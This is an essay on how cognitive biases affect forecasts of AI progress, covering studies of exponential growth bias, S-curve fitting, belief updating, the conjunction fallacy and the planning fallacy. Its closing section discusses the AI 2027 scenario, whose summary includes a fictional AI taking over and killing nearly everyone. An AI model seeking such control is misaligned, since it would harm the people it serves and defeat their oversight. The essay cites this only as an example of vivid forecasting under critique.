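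In Meikle's second study, which tested forecasts more directly, the public forecast earlier dates than AI experts had, contrary to his prediction. The median member of the public gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts, and a 50% chance of a computer passing an hour-long Turing test by 2030, compared with 2040. The expert surveys were several years older, so the comparison is loose, but it provides no evidence that the public expected slower progress.

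Meikle switched to bank deposits to measure the bias itself. At 10% annual growth, 61% of people underestimated a deposit's value after 20 years, and 79% underestimated it after 40 years. At 50% growth, nearly everyone guessed too low. Meikle reasoned that people would also underestimate progress in computing, because it has grown quickly for decades. That is plausible, but he didn't test it in his dissertation.

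In another of Meikle's studies, 802 people chose how the intelligence of computers compared with that of humans or chimpanzees, and how fast computers were improving. They then saw what their two answers implied after 50 years. Someone who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent, but chose 50% annual improvement, learned that computers would end up about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 4.3 for the comparison with humans and 4.5 for the one with chimpanzees, not far above the midpoint. Meikle attributes the difference to a reluctance to accept unwelcome conclusions. A simpler possible explanation for the lukewarm agreement in both groups is that people doubted the growth could continue for 50 years.

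There is little direct evidence on technology. It comes mainly from one dissertation with online participants, which found no lag between public and expert forecasts. A better test would show people the early record of many real technologies, including some that stalled, and compare their forecasts with what followed.

### Exponential or S-shaped?

Doubting that growth will continue is often reasonable, because real growth usually reaches a limit. But Schonger and Sele's problem specified 26% daily growth for 30 days, so a student who expected the disease to slow down was answering a different question. Students who saw the same growth expressed as doubling times did much better, so an expectation of slowing can't explain the whole error. It could explain more of the error in the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, who used real data from hard-hit countries. Slower growth might have been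 a sensible forecast from the first three weeks, but it would still have looked biased because the researchers picked countries where cases had soared.

Technologies often follow an S-shaped curve, which rises almost exponentially, bends and levels off. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why the early part of such a curve can't settle where it will bend. The standard version, the logistic curve, obeys this equation:

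speed of growth = k × (1 − y/L) × y

Here y is the current level, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. We can therefore estimate k from the early data, but we can learn very little about L.

If the five-hour time horizon of January 2026 would double every four months without a ceiling, the current doubling time would be about 4.2 months with a ceiling of 100 hours and about 4.02 months with a ceiling of 1,000 hours. METR's error bars are far too wide to separate these, so the early readings have a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two ceilings. Yet the curve would start to flatten after about 17 months under the lower ceiling and about 31 months under the higher one.

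Even perfect measurements might not reveal where growth will stop. Sandberg and colleagues describe curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, so no amount of earlier data could distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Forecasters who fit an S-curve anyway tend to predict that growth will slow too soon. In a simulated epidemic, the fitted bend stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real bend arrived. Early estimates of the ceiling also tend towards twice the current level. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters have kept announcing an imminent peak while production has grown. These examples were selected, so they don't establish how common the error is, but they show that a forecaster can calculate correctly and still expect growth to end sooner than it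 does.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, less than six months before the newest system was released. The S-curve fits the data more closely than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340.

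That comparison favours the S-curve for reasons unrelated to the future of AI. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, and the S-curve has an extra adjustable parameter. Squared error in plain minutes also gives the longest horizons nearly all the influence. A 10% miss on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds 188 to the total, while predicting eight minutes for a four-minute horizon adds only 16. The position of the bend therefore depends mostly on a handful of recent systems. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that their models have more parameters.

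Later measurements went against the fitted curve. A logistic curve bends at half its ceiling, and GPT-5, released two months after the supposed bend, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. If the curve passes close to that point, its ceiling must be below about four and a half hours, and the five-hour horizon of January 2026 was already above that. A single reading could be a measurement error, but Cotra later concluded that her forecast from that month had underestimated AI capabilities. A new S-curve could fit the longer horizons by bending later, which is the drift that Sandberg and colleagues describe.

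Ge and colleagues also offer a second model, in which overall capability is the product of two S-curves, one for a language model's basic abilities and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. The first bends in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. They argue mathematically that a new technology can keep overall growth going after an older one levels off, so progress stalls only when breakthroughs stop. They present this as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth and say that the data alone can't rule out either. Choosing between them requires knowledge of what drives progress and what might limit it, which is also the main remedy Sandberg and colleagues recommend.

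Two questions would show whether Ruth is misjudging the growth or doubting that it will last. First, if AI's time horizon started at five hours and doubled every four months, how long would it be in two years? The answer is 320 hours, or eight working weeks, and a guess of 40 hours would be a sign of exponential growth bias. Second, how likely is the doubling to continue for that long? If Ruth answers the first question correctly and gives a low probability for the second, the experiments on compounding growth provide no reason to call her biased. Omar could also answer the first correctly and be far too sure of his answer to the second.

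## Experiments on confidence and the strength of evidence

Omar's confidence that the doubling will last depends on how he weighs the evidence for it. People can become too confident after seeing a vivid demonstration, and can remain less confident than they should be after seeing many dull but reliable measurements. Psychologists have produced both errors in the laboratory, often in the same people, and can partly predict which one will occur.

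### Striking evidence and reliable evidence

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence, which is how striking it is, from its weight, which is how reliable or plentiful it is. In a letter of recommendation, the warmth of the praise is the strength and the credibility of the writer is the weight. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) reports their experiments, which showed that people respond too much to strength compared with weight. They are therefore overconfident when strength is high and weight is low, and underconfident when strength is low and weight is high.

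In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) illustrate the idea with a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time, where the task is to work out whether that side is heads or tails. Four heads in five flips looks convincing because 80% of the flips were heads, while 32 heads in 60 flips looks like almost no evidence because only 53% were.

The longer run is stronger evidence that the coin favours heads, although people tend to find the short run more convincing. Each head multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and each tail divides them by the same number, so only the surplus of heads over tails matters. The surplus is three in the short run and four in the long one. Starting from even odds, the probability that the coin favours heads is therefore 93% after the short run and 97% after the long one.

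Outside the laboratory, their reluctance would be partly reasonable. A coin that favours heads 70% of the time would give 32 or fewer heads in 60 flips less than once in a hundred tries. Someone who got that result with a coin found in the street should therefore suspect that it was fair, but the problem as stated rules out a fair coin.

The distinction also resolved an old disagreement. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards found that people revised their beliefs too little, while Tversky and Daniel Kahneman later found that researchers trusted small studies too much. Edwards had shown people large samples that leaned only moderately one way, while the researchers Tversky and Kahneman studied were judging fairly strong effects in small samples. In another of Tversky's studies with Griffin, people predicted how they and someone they had just met would play a series of games in which each player could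 cooperate or defect. They were overconfident in their predictions about the other person and slightly underconfident in those about themselves, although they knew themselves much better.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to an X-ray manufacturing method, took this for a fundamental shift in the industry and moved large resources into it. The shift didn't happen. A decade earlier, the bicycle maker Schwinn had dismissed the mountain bike as a fad. As a result, Schwinn lost its lead in the American market, and the mistake contributed to its eventual bankruptcy. Massey and Wu tell both stories but caution that anyone can find examples of either mistake in hindsight.

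Their experiments replace the industry with two urns, one mostly red and one mostly blue. A computer draws ten balls, one at a time. It starts with the red urn, but before each draw it may switch permanently to the blue one. After each ball, participants estimate the probability that the switch has happened. They know how likely a switch is before each draw and how different the urns are, which determines how clear a signal each ball provides.

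The table shows the probability of a switch in two systems when the first two balls are both blue. In the noisy, stable system, one urn is 60% red and the other is 60% blue, and the chance of a switch before each draw is 5%. In the clear, unstable system, one urn is 90% red and the other is 90% blue, and the chance is 20%.

| What happened | Noisy and stable | Clear and unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Switch before the first ball | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0180 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.1620 |
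| Switch between the two balls | 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0114 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0144 |
| No switch | 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.1444 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.0064 |
| Probability of a switch | 0.0294/0.1738 = 17% | 0.1764/0.1828 = 96% |

Someone who said 60% in both cases would overreact in the first system and underreact in the second. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, the tendency to attend more to the latest signal than to how noisy signals are and how often conditions change.

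In the first experiment, 40 students at the University of Chicago each played 18 rounds across 12 systems, with small payments for accuracy. In the clearest and least stable system, a blue ball typically raised their probability by 12 percentage points when it should have raised it by 23. In the noisiest and most stable system, a blue ball typically raised their probability by 2 points instead of 6. The experiment supports the relative prediction that underreaction grows as signals become clearer and changes become more frequent. It doesn't show that people generally overreact to noisy signals, because the students underreacted in 11 of the 12 systems.

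Ordinary carelessness could produce a similar pattern, because if the right answer is close to 100%, nearly every error will be too low. Massey and Wu therefore ran a second experiment, with 32 students, using sequences of balls that justified the same probability in different systems. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones justified a probability of 41% in a noisy, stable system, as did red, red, blue, red, blue, red in a clearer, less stable one. The students overreacted most in the noisy, stable systems and underreacted most in the clear, unstable ones.

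A third experiment asked 50 students to predict the colour of the next ball, for nine cents per correct answer. They should have started predicting blue once the blue urn became more likely than the red one. When they first predicted blue, the correct probability of the blue urn averaged 11% in the noisiest and most stable system and 90% in the clearest and least stable one. Bias doesn't fully explain either figure. A few guesses made on a hunch would lower the 11% average, and a single blue ball in the clear system can raise the correct probability from 20% to 75%, so even a perfect forecaster could start predicting blue well above 50%. Still, the students changed their predictions 42% more often than a perfect forecaster would have.

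### Does practice help?

Massey and Wu's students faced a different system in each round, so they had little chance to learn any of them. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave each of 240 students 20 rounds in a single system and told them after each round whether and when the system had switched. The theory predicts which system in each of 48 pairs should show more underreaction. The prediction was right for 43 pairs over the whole experiment and still for 40 in the last four rounds. Most of the learning took place in systems with clear signals.

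Li and colleagues found that most students answered roughly as if they added a fixed amount for each blue ball and subtracted a fixed amount for each red one. The best amount to add was about 5 points in the noisiest, most stable system and 58 points in the clearest, least stable one. A student who added 25 points in both would overreact in the first and underreact in the second.

Students learned less when feedback was inconsistent, meaning that the response that would have earned the most in one round often did badly in the next. Feedback outside the laboratory tends to be even worse, because it arrives late and is hard to interpret. A person who follows a technology may see only a few real changes of trend in a career, compared with the students' 20 rounds in an afternoon.

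In *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, Wang, Wu and Wu found the same pattern in 30 people who did the urn task in a brain scanner. They answered as if a 1% chance of switching were about 4%, and a 10% chance about 7%. A reviewer for *eLife* objected that many other models could fit these data. People might pull every number towards the average for the experiment, shift their answers towards 50%, or in some cases ignore the numbers. Wang and colleagues replied that Massey and Wu had already dealt with regression to the mean, partly through the matched sequences, and that comparing models was not their main aim.

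The matched sequences rule out random error around the right answer, but people may be systematically pulling unfamiliar numbers towards an average. The pattern is therefore well established, but its cause is still uncertain. The cause matters when applying the results to technology. This pull is a mistake when the experimenter has just stated the correct figure, but it may be sensible when nobody knows how often trends change.

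### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, build a theory on a similar idea. People usually know which way a piece of news points but only roughly how much it should count, so they treat its strength as closer to average than it is. They therefore overinfer from weak signals and underinfer from strong ones. A "strong" signal here is one with a high likelihood ratio, whether that comes from what Griffin and Tversky call strength or from what they call weight.

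In an online test of the theory, 500 people saw a card from one of two equally likely decks. One deck had more spades, and the other had more diamonds by the same margin. If 55% of the cards in the first deck were spades, a spade had an accuracy of 55%, and the right answer was a 55% chance that it came from that deck. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the exact answer hard to work out.

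Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. They overinferred when a signal's accuracy was below 60% and underinferred when it was two-thirds or more. The switch came at about 64%. They treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. Earlier comparable experiments had never used an accuracy below 60%, which may explain why Benjamin's review found mostly underinference.

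A simple formula fits the average response:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A card with 95% accuracy has a likelihood ratio of 19 and a strength of 2.94. The formula gives a perceived strength of 2.00, so a typical participant would say 88%. A card with 51% accuracy has a strength of 0.04. The formula nearly doubles this, but the answer only rises from 51% to 52%. Overrating a weak signal does little harm in a single judgment, though it could do more if many weak signals arrive one after another.

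In a second experiment with another 500 people, the decks had unequal starting chances, and the same pattern appeared. The pattern was stronger in people who had less practice at the task or whose answers were more erratic. Augenblick and colleagues also let people in the first experiment pay to see cards, and these participants bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones. Someone who followed AI news this way would spend too much time on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence.

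The card task resembles a maths test, so the researchers also asked 500 American basketball fans to read about a close game and estimate each team's chance of winning after every made or missed shot. A basket in the last few minutes is much stronger evidence of who will win than the same basket early in the game. Compared with estimates from past games, the fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the correct weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of the correct weight. They switched from overreacting to underreacting in the third quarter.

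### Betting and options markets

Real markets have higher stakes, but no one knows the correct probability at each moment. Augenblick and colleagues therefore used Augenblick and Rabin's test, which compares the movement in a probability p with the fall in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p).

Suppose the betting odds on a team imply a 50% chance of winning, rise to 53% and fall back to 50%. The movement is 0.03² + 0.03², or 0.0018, but uncertainty hasn't fallen. If this happens often, traders are overreacting to news that contains little information. When traders underreact, the movement is smaller than the fall in uncertainty. For example, if a probability rises from 50% to 100% in ten steps of five points, the movement is only 0.025, while uncertainty falls by 0.25. That could happen once by chance, but if it happened regularly, a trader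 could profit by betting after the first step that the rise would continue.

The researchers applied the test separately to different stages of an event, because news usually becomes more informative as the end approaches. They used more than five million transactions on about 260,000 sporting events. In all five sports, movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty early in the game and fell below it later. In basketball the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to when it had for the fans. Options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, showed a similar pattern between 1996 and 2018. The probabilities implied by their prices moved too much until about ten trading days before expiry.

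These results extend the pattern to people with money at stake, but they are weaker evidence about its cause. Prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, and other mistakes, such as neglecting the starting odds, can also produce excess movement.

### When the pattern breaks

In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, Bastianello and Imas (2026) model people as starting from an expectation based on experience and adjusting it only partly to the details of a signal. If people neglect one relevant feature, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. If they neglect several, ignoring one feature can make them too sensitive to another, and they may overreact to both weak and strong signals. For example, someone might count ten reports of faster progress without noticing that they all rely on the same measurement, and could then overreact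 even if the measurement was good.

Individuals also differ a great deal. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2024) measured several biases in one laboratory experiment and found that most averaged out across the group. Overinference also looked less common once the analysis allowed for other distortions. The most common bias was the hot-hand fallacy, the belief that a streak is likely to continue when it isn't. Someone who becomes certain of rapid progress after three impressive launches may be expecting the streak to continue, even if they judged each launch correctly.

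### Ranges that are too narrow

When people give ranges instead of probabilities, they usually make the ranges too narrow, an error called overprecision. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students to estimate unfamiliar quantities, giving ranges wide enough to have only a 2% chance of missing the true value. The ranges missed about 40% of the time. After the students saw their results and answered new questions, their ranges still missed about 20% of the time.

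Experience in a field doesn't remove the problem. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,000 forecasts of stock market returns from American financial executives, who were supposed to give ranges with an 80% chance of containing the actual return. Only 36% of the ranges contained it. If the executives' best guesses were unbiased and their errors followed a bell curve, their ranges were about 2.7 times too narrow. The forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same market.

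Griffin and Tversky's distinction offers one way to reconcile narrow ranges with the finding that people underreact to strong evidence. People asked about an unfamiliar quantity or next year's stock market often have a definite impression based on little reliable information, which is when Griffin and Tversky would expect overconfidence. Someone with a large body of reliable data might instead give a range that was too wide.

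### From urns to product launches

None of these experiments asked people to judge the pace of a technology, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. A product launch is often evidence of high strength but low weight, because the company chooses what to demonstrate, one system may be an outlier, and the measurements are noisy. If the findings carry over, people will tend to change their minds too much after each launch. They will tend to change their minds too little in response to a lasting acceleration, which shows up as a series of measurements that agree with one another but are not very exciting individually.

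The card-deck formula gives a rough idea of the size of these errors. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds between a fast and a slow trend. If ten launches are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favour of the fast trend, together they justify a 72% probability of that trend, but someone who applied the formula to each launch would reach 81%. Four independent measurements with a combined likelihood ratio of 12 justify 92%, but someone who judged them as a single strong signal would reach only 85%. The launches and the measurements would then seem almost equally convincing, although the measurements' combined likelihood ratio is more than four times as large.

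The calculation assumes that people judge launches one at a time and measurements all together. Augenblick and colleagues found that people respond less to several cards than to one card as strong as all of them combined, so a forecaster who saw the measurements as four separate signals might respond differently.

Overreacting to a launch can make change seem faster than it is if the launch impresses people, or slower if it disappoints them. Underreaction errs in a clearer direction, making change seem too slow after a real acceleration and too fast after a real slowdown. Ruth and Omar could each make both errors. Omar, for example, could get too excited about a launch and then raise his estimate too little when the trend really does speed up.

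The options market suggests another prediction. Today's news is usually weak evidence about the value of the S&P 500 in three months but strong evidence about its value tomorrow. If AI is similar, a launch should move forecasts for 2040 too much and forecasts for the next few months too little. Augenblick and colleagues cite other experiments and surveys in which overreaction shrank as changes became longer lasting, and often turned into underreaction.

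All of this applies only to news that people notice and whose direction they understand. According to the theory, people generally underreact when they aren't sure which way a signal points. When METR revised its tasks, for example, a reader could easily have been unsure whether the new estimates reflected faster progress or only a different test. If Ruth doesn't follow AI launches, she can't overreact to them.

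## Experiments on stories and detailed scenarios

A story about the future can change Ruth's mind even if it tells her nothing new. Suppose she reads an account of how AI takes over most work by 2030. A good writer could have produced it whether or not the change was coming, so its existence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change her odds. She would have good reason to change them if the story described a route to the outcome that she had overlooked in her earlier estimate. But people also raise their estimates when a story only makes an outcome easier to picture.

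### Details that make a forecast seem likelier

The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break this rule, an error they named the conjunction fallacy. Their best-known problem describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so she can't be more likely to be both. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the students were judging how closely Linda resembled each description.

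A plausible cause, like a good resemblance, can make a detailed scenario seem more likely than one of its parts. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for both events. Students made a similar error when they estimated a 2.2% probability of a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, but a 3.1% probability of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

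Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Those who read about the invasion of Poland also learned of a cause of suspension that the others may not have considered, so perhaps the 0.47% estimate was sensible and the other group's 0.14% was too low. Even so, the estimates depended on which details the question mentioned. People may underestimate the chance of a bare forecast such as "AI will do most work by 2035" because they can't think of how it would happen, and overestimate the chance of a detailed version.

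The size of the effect depends heavily on wording. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When other students estimated how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% made this error. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many biases disappear when people reason about frequencies like these. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Leung, Wong and colleagues tested the effect again with 1,032 participants. It appeared for Linda but not for a second character, James, and they found no sign that people were misreading "and". Payment helps a little. Yechiam and Zeif (2023) pooled results for 3,276 people in *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* and found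 that it raised the odds of a correct answer by 40%.

The Linda result is solid, but it doesn't mean that every added detail makes a forecast more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, and they warned that the problems couldn't show how common the error is.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

People can become more confident in an outcome by writing their own explanation for it. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients, then explained something a patient might have done later, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Participants knew that the event was hypothetical, but explaining it made them think it more likely.

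Imagining any one of several possible outcomes can make that outcome seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 students imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, students who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game than students who imagined a bad one, but the two groups did not differ in this way when forecasting the team's win-loss record. Students who also explained the outcome gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it.

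Imagining an event can also change what people do. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found in 1982 that homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. But imagining an event can make it seem more or less likely depending on how easily people can picture it, according to Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, a reprint of work from the 1980s). A disease with headaches and aching muscles is easy to imagine having, but one with an inflamed liver is harder, and the difficulty of imagining it can make it seem less likely.

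The psychologist Derek Koehler proposed a different mechanism in a review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). To explain an outcome, a person temporarily assumes it is true and checks how well the evidence fits. Meanwhile, they interpret ambiguous evidence in the outcome's favour and stop looking for alternatives. Suppose Omar tries to explain how AI could automate most research by 2029. He would remember the coding benchmarks that fit, and he might never ask whether they would also fit if automation took until 2045.

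Hirt and Markman call the explanation effect robust, and one of the studies they cite found that it lasted at least a week. But most of the experiments are old, and they usually asked students about questions on which they had no strong opinion. Ruth and Omar have thought about AI for years, so a single exercise might affect them less. Repetition may matter more for them. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, a brain-scanning experiment with 22 people, participants gave an average plausibility rating of 2.93 to future events they had imagined often and 2.60 to those they had imagined less often.

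Explaining a different outcome reduces the bias. In Hirt and Markman's experiments, any alternative that people found plausible worked, even if it wasn't the opposite of the first outcome. It apparently worked because it prompted people to think of still more possibilities.

### Splitting an event and hearing one side

A forecaster can also make an outcome seem more probable by dividing it into parts. In a 1994 study, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students how likely a randomly chosen American was to die of various causes. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates were 22%, 18% and 33%, a total of 73%. Tversky and Koehler argued that people judge a description by how much support for it comes to mind, and that specific descriptions bring more support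 to mind than general ones.

Psychologists have found this result many times when people judge the parts separately, but much less consistently when a single question lists the parts. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing unusual diseases could lower the estimate for all deaths from disease, presumably because those diseases bring few deaths to mind. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) reversed the effect in another way. Across 13 experiments, people thought an outcome less likely after they learned the probability of each pathway to it. Each of those probabilities has to be lower than the total, and the small numbers seem to make the outcome itself look less likely.

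An advocate could use either technique on Ruth. She may raise her estimate that AI will transform at least one industry if Omar lists the industries it might transform, and lower it if a sceptic lists the same industries with "4%" beside each.

Most arguments about AI also present only one side. In 1996, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky studied the effect of one-sided arguments using descriptions of legal disputes. Some participants read one party's arguments, others read both, and all predicted how a jury would decide. Those who read one side tended to favour it in their predictions, although they knew the other side's case was missing and could have guessed much of it. They were also more confident than people who read both sides, and generally less accurate. Asking them to consider the strength of the missing case reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it. People can easily form a coherent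 story from one-sided evidence, which may be why it made them more confident.

### Plans as stories

A plan is a story about one's own work, and people tend to believe it even when they know their earlier plans failed. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured it by comparing students' predictions with when they finished. In one study, 37 students near the end of an honours thesis each made three predictions. In another, 104 students chose tasks they intended to complete within a week, such as writing an essay or repairing a bicycle.

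| Task and prediction | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, if everything went as well as possible | 27.4 | 55.5 | 11% |
| Thesis, best estimate | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Thesis, if everything went as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 55.5 | 49% |
| Academic task | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Non-academic task | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |

The averages for the thesis leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer. The students were also overconfident. On average, they were 74% sure of meeting their predicted dates for the academic tasks, but they met only 37% of them. The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer on their theses usually did, with a correlation of 0.77.

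A further study recorded what students said aloud while they made their predictions. Of their thoughts, 71% were about plans for the task, 7% about past experience and only 3% about possible future problems. Reminding students of their past assignments hardly helped. Buehler and colleagues then had some students write a plausible story in which they finished a new assignment as close to the deadline as usual. On average, these students predicted they would take 7.0 days, and they took 7.0. The exercise removed the average bias, but individual predictions missed by as much as before. Reference-class forecasting, a formal remedy for late projects, also starts from past cases.

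The basic result has held up well, and *Backward planning* lists studies that found it in personal, academic and work-related tasks. The explanation is less certain for large projects because, as Buehler and colleagues acknowledge, officials may deliberately promise early dates to win approval.

The planning fallacy applies to people's predictions about their own work. Buehler and colleagues found that observers overestimated how long someone else would take to finish. Most people who forecast AI are observing other people's work. The planning fallacy is therefore a reason to distrust an AI company's schedule for its own next system, but a much weaker reason to distrust an outsider who predicts early arrival.

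### Multiplying along a chain

Plans and scenarios both consist of steps that all have to happen. Suppose Omar's story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The probability of the whole story is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%, so the story will probably fail somewhere even though each step is likely. This calculation is a useful check on any detailed scenario, but it can also mislead.

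The 80% must be the chance of each step given that the earlier steps have happened. People often supply the chance of each step considered alone, and this can give a very different answer if the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research is going fast. Each of the six steps has a 95% chance if it is and a 35% chance if it isn't. Considered alone, each step still has a probability of 80%, because 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80. The probability that all six happen is now:

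0.75 × 0.95⁶ + 0.25 × 0.35⁶ = 0.55

That is more than twice the figure from simple multiplication. If Omar's first few steps succeeded, that would be evidence that research is going fast, so he should become more confident in the rest. But early success could also make later steps less likely, for example by leading governments to restrict AI, and the true figure could then be well below 26%.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can go badly wrong. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential nominee. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. One such event doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but Silver later accepted that the stages weren't independent. A candidate who survives the first few has shown an appeal to voters that will probably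 help with the others. Someone who wants a low number can also keep dividing a process into more stages, because few people will assign a 99% chance of passing a stage that sounds like an obstacle.

Even a correct figure for the chain is only the probability of that story, and the same outcome may come about in other ways. If Omar's story has a 26% chance, and there is a 40% chance of reaching the same outcome some other way if the story fails, the probability of the outcome is 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.40, or about 56%. Tversky and Kahneman warned that forecasters who rely on scenarios overrate outcomes that need a sequence of likely steps, compared with equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. Ruth could reject Omar's story because of the 26% figure, but she would need to consider the other ways of reaching the outcome before rejecting his conclusion.

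### Stories of takeover and stories of bubbles

None of these mechanisms favours fast change over slow. Just as Carroll's students leaned towards whichever candidate they had imagined, a reader who pictures machines taking control within three years will probably find rapid change more likely, and one who pictures investors losing their nerve, half-built data centres standing empty and researchers moving to other fields will probably find it less likely. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that films could make AI seem more or less dangerous depending on how they portray it, but they don't test this with an experiment.

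The bubble story is also a chain of events. Revenue has to disappoint, investors have to withdraw, companies have to cut their spending, progress has to stall as a result, and the forecast period has to end without anyone else restarting it. If each of these five steps is 80% likely, the whole story is about 33% likely. The weakest step may be the one from financial losses to stalled progress. Share prices collapsed after 2000, but people kept coming online, and many of the things investors had expected of the internet happened later. If Ruth accepts the bubble story because she has seen bubbles before, she may be treating evidence about share prices as evidence about the pace of AI.

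Familiarity could even give the sceptical story an advantage. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* argues that people find it easier to construct futures that follow a familiar script than unprecedented ones with abrupt changes. Together with Sherman and colleagues' finding about hard-to-imagine diseases, this suggests that people may underrate transformative change because they can't picture it. But science fiction has made the machine takeover a familiar script too. No experiment has shown which story influences forecasts of AI more.

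### The dispute over AI 2027

The best-known detailed scenario about AI is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published with AI Futures in April 2025. It describes the next few years almost month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain automates its coding in early 2027 and uses its AI to speed up its own research. By the end of the year, it has systems far beyond human ability. Chinese spies also steal one of its models. The scenario then divides into two endings. In one, the AI takes over and kills nearly everyone, and in the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

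Long before AI 2027 appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* that added details can make a forecast seem more plausible while making it less probable. He invited readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. Yudkowsky is among the people most alarmed about AI, so sceptics aren't the only ones who raise this objection. Critics of AI 2027 argued that it was more vivid than its evidence justified. Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that the forecast didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence.

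A physicist who writes as titotal examined the model behind the dates. One version assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon would take less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time, even an infinite number of doublings will be over within 50 months. The forecast then depends very little on how capable AI is today, because the assumption guarantees an early date. Readers are likely to remember OpenBrain and the spies, but those details have no bearing on whether the assumption is right.

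AI Futures replied to the worry about detail when it published the scenario. It said that working through a whole story had raised questions and connections its team would otherwise have missed, and that concrete predictions would let people judge years later who had been right. It also offered prizes for rival scenarios. The argument about the model supports part of this reply. Titotal could find the assumption because AI Futures had published it, and AI Futures has since built a new model. People have also scored the scenario's early predictions, which they could not do with a warning that AI will change everything soon.

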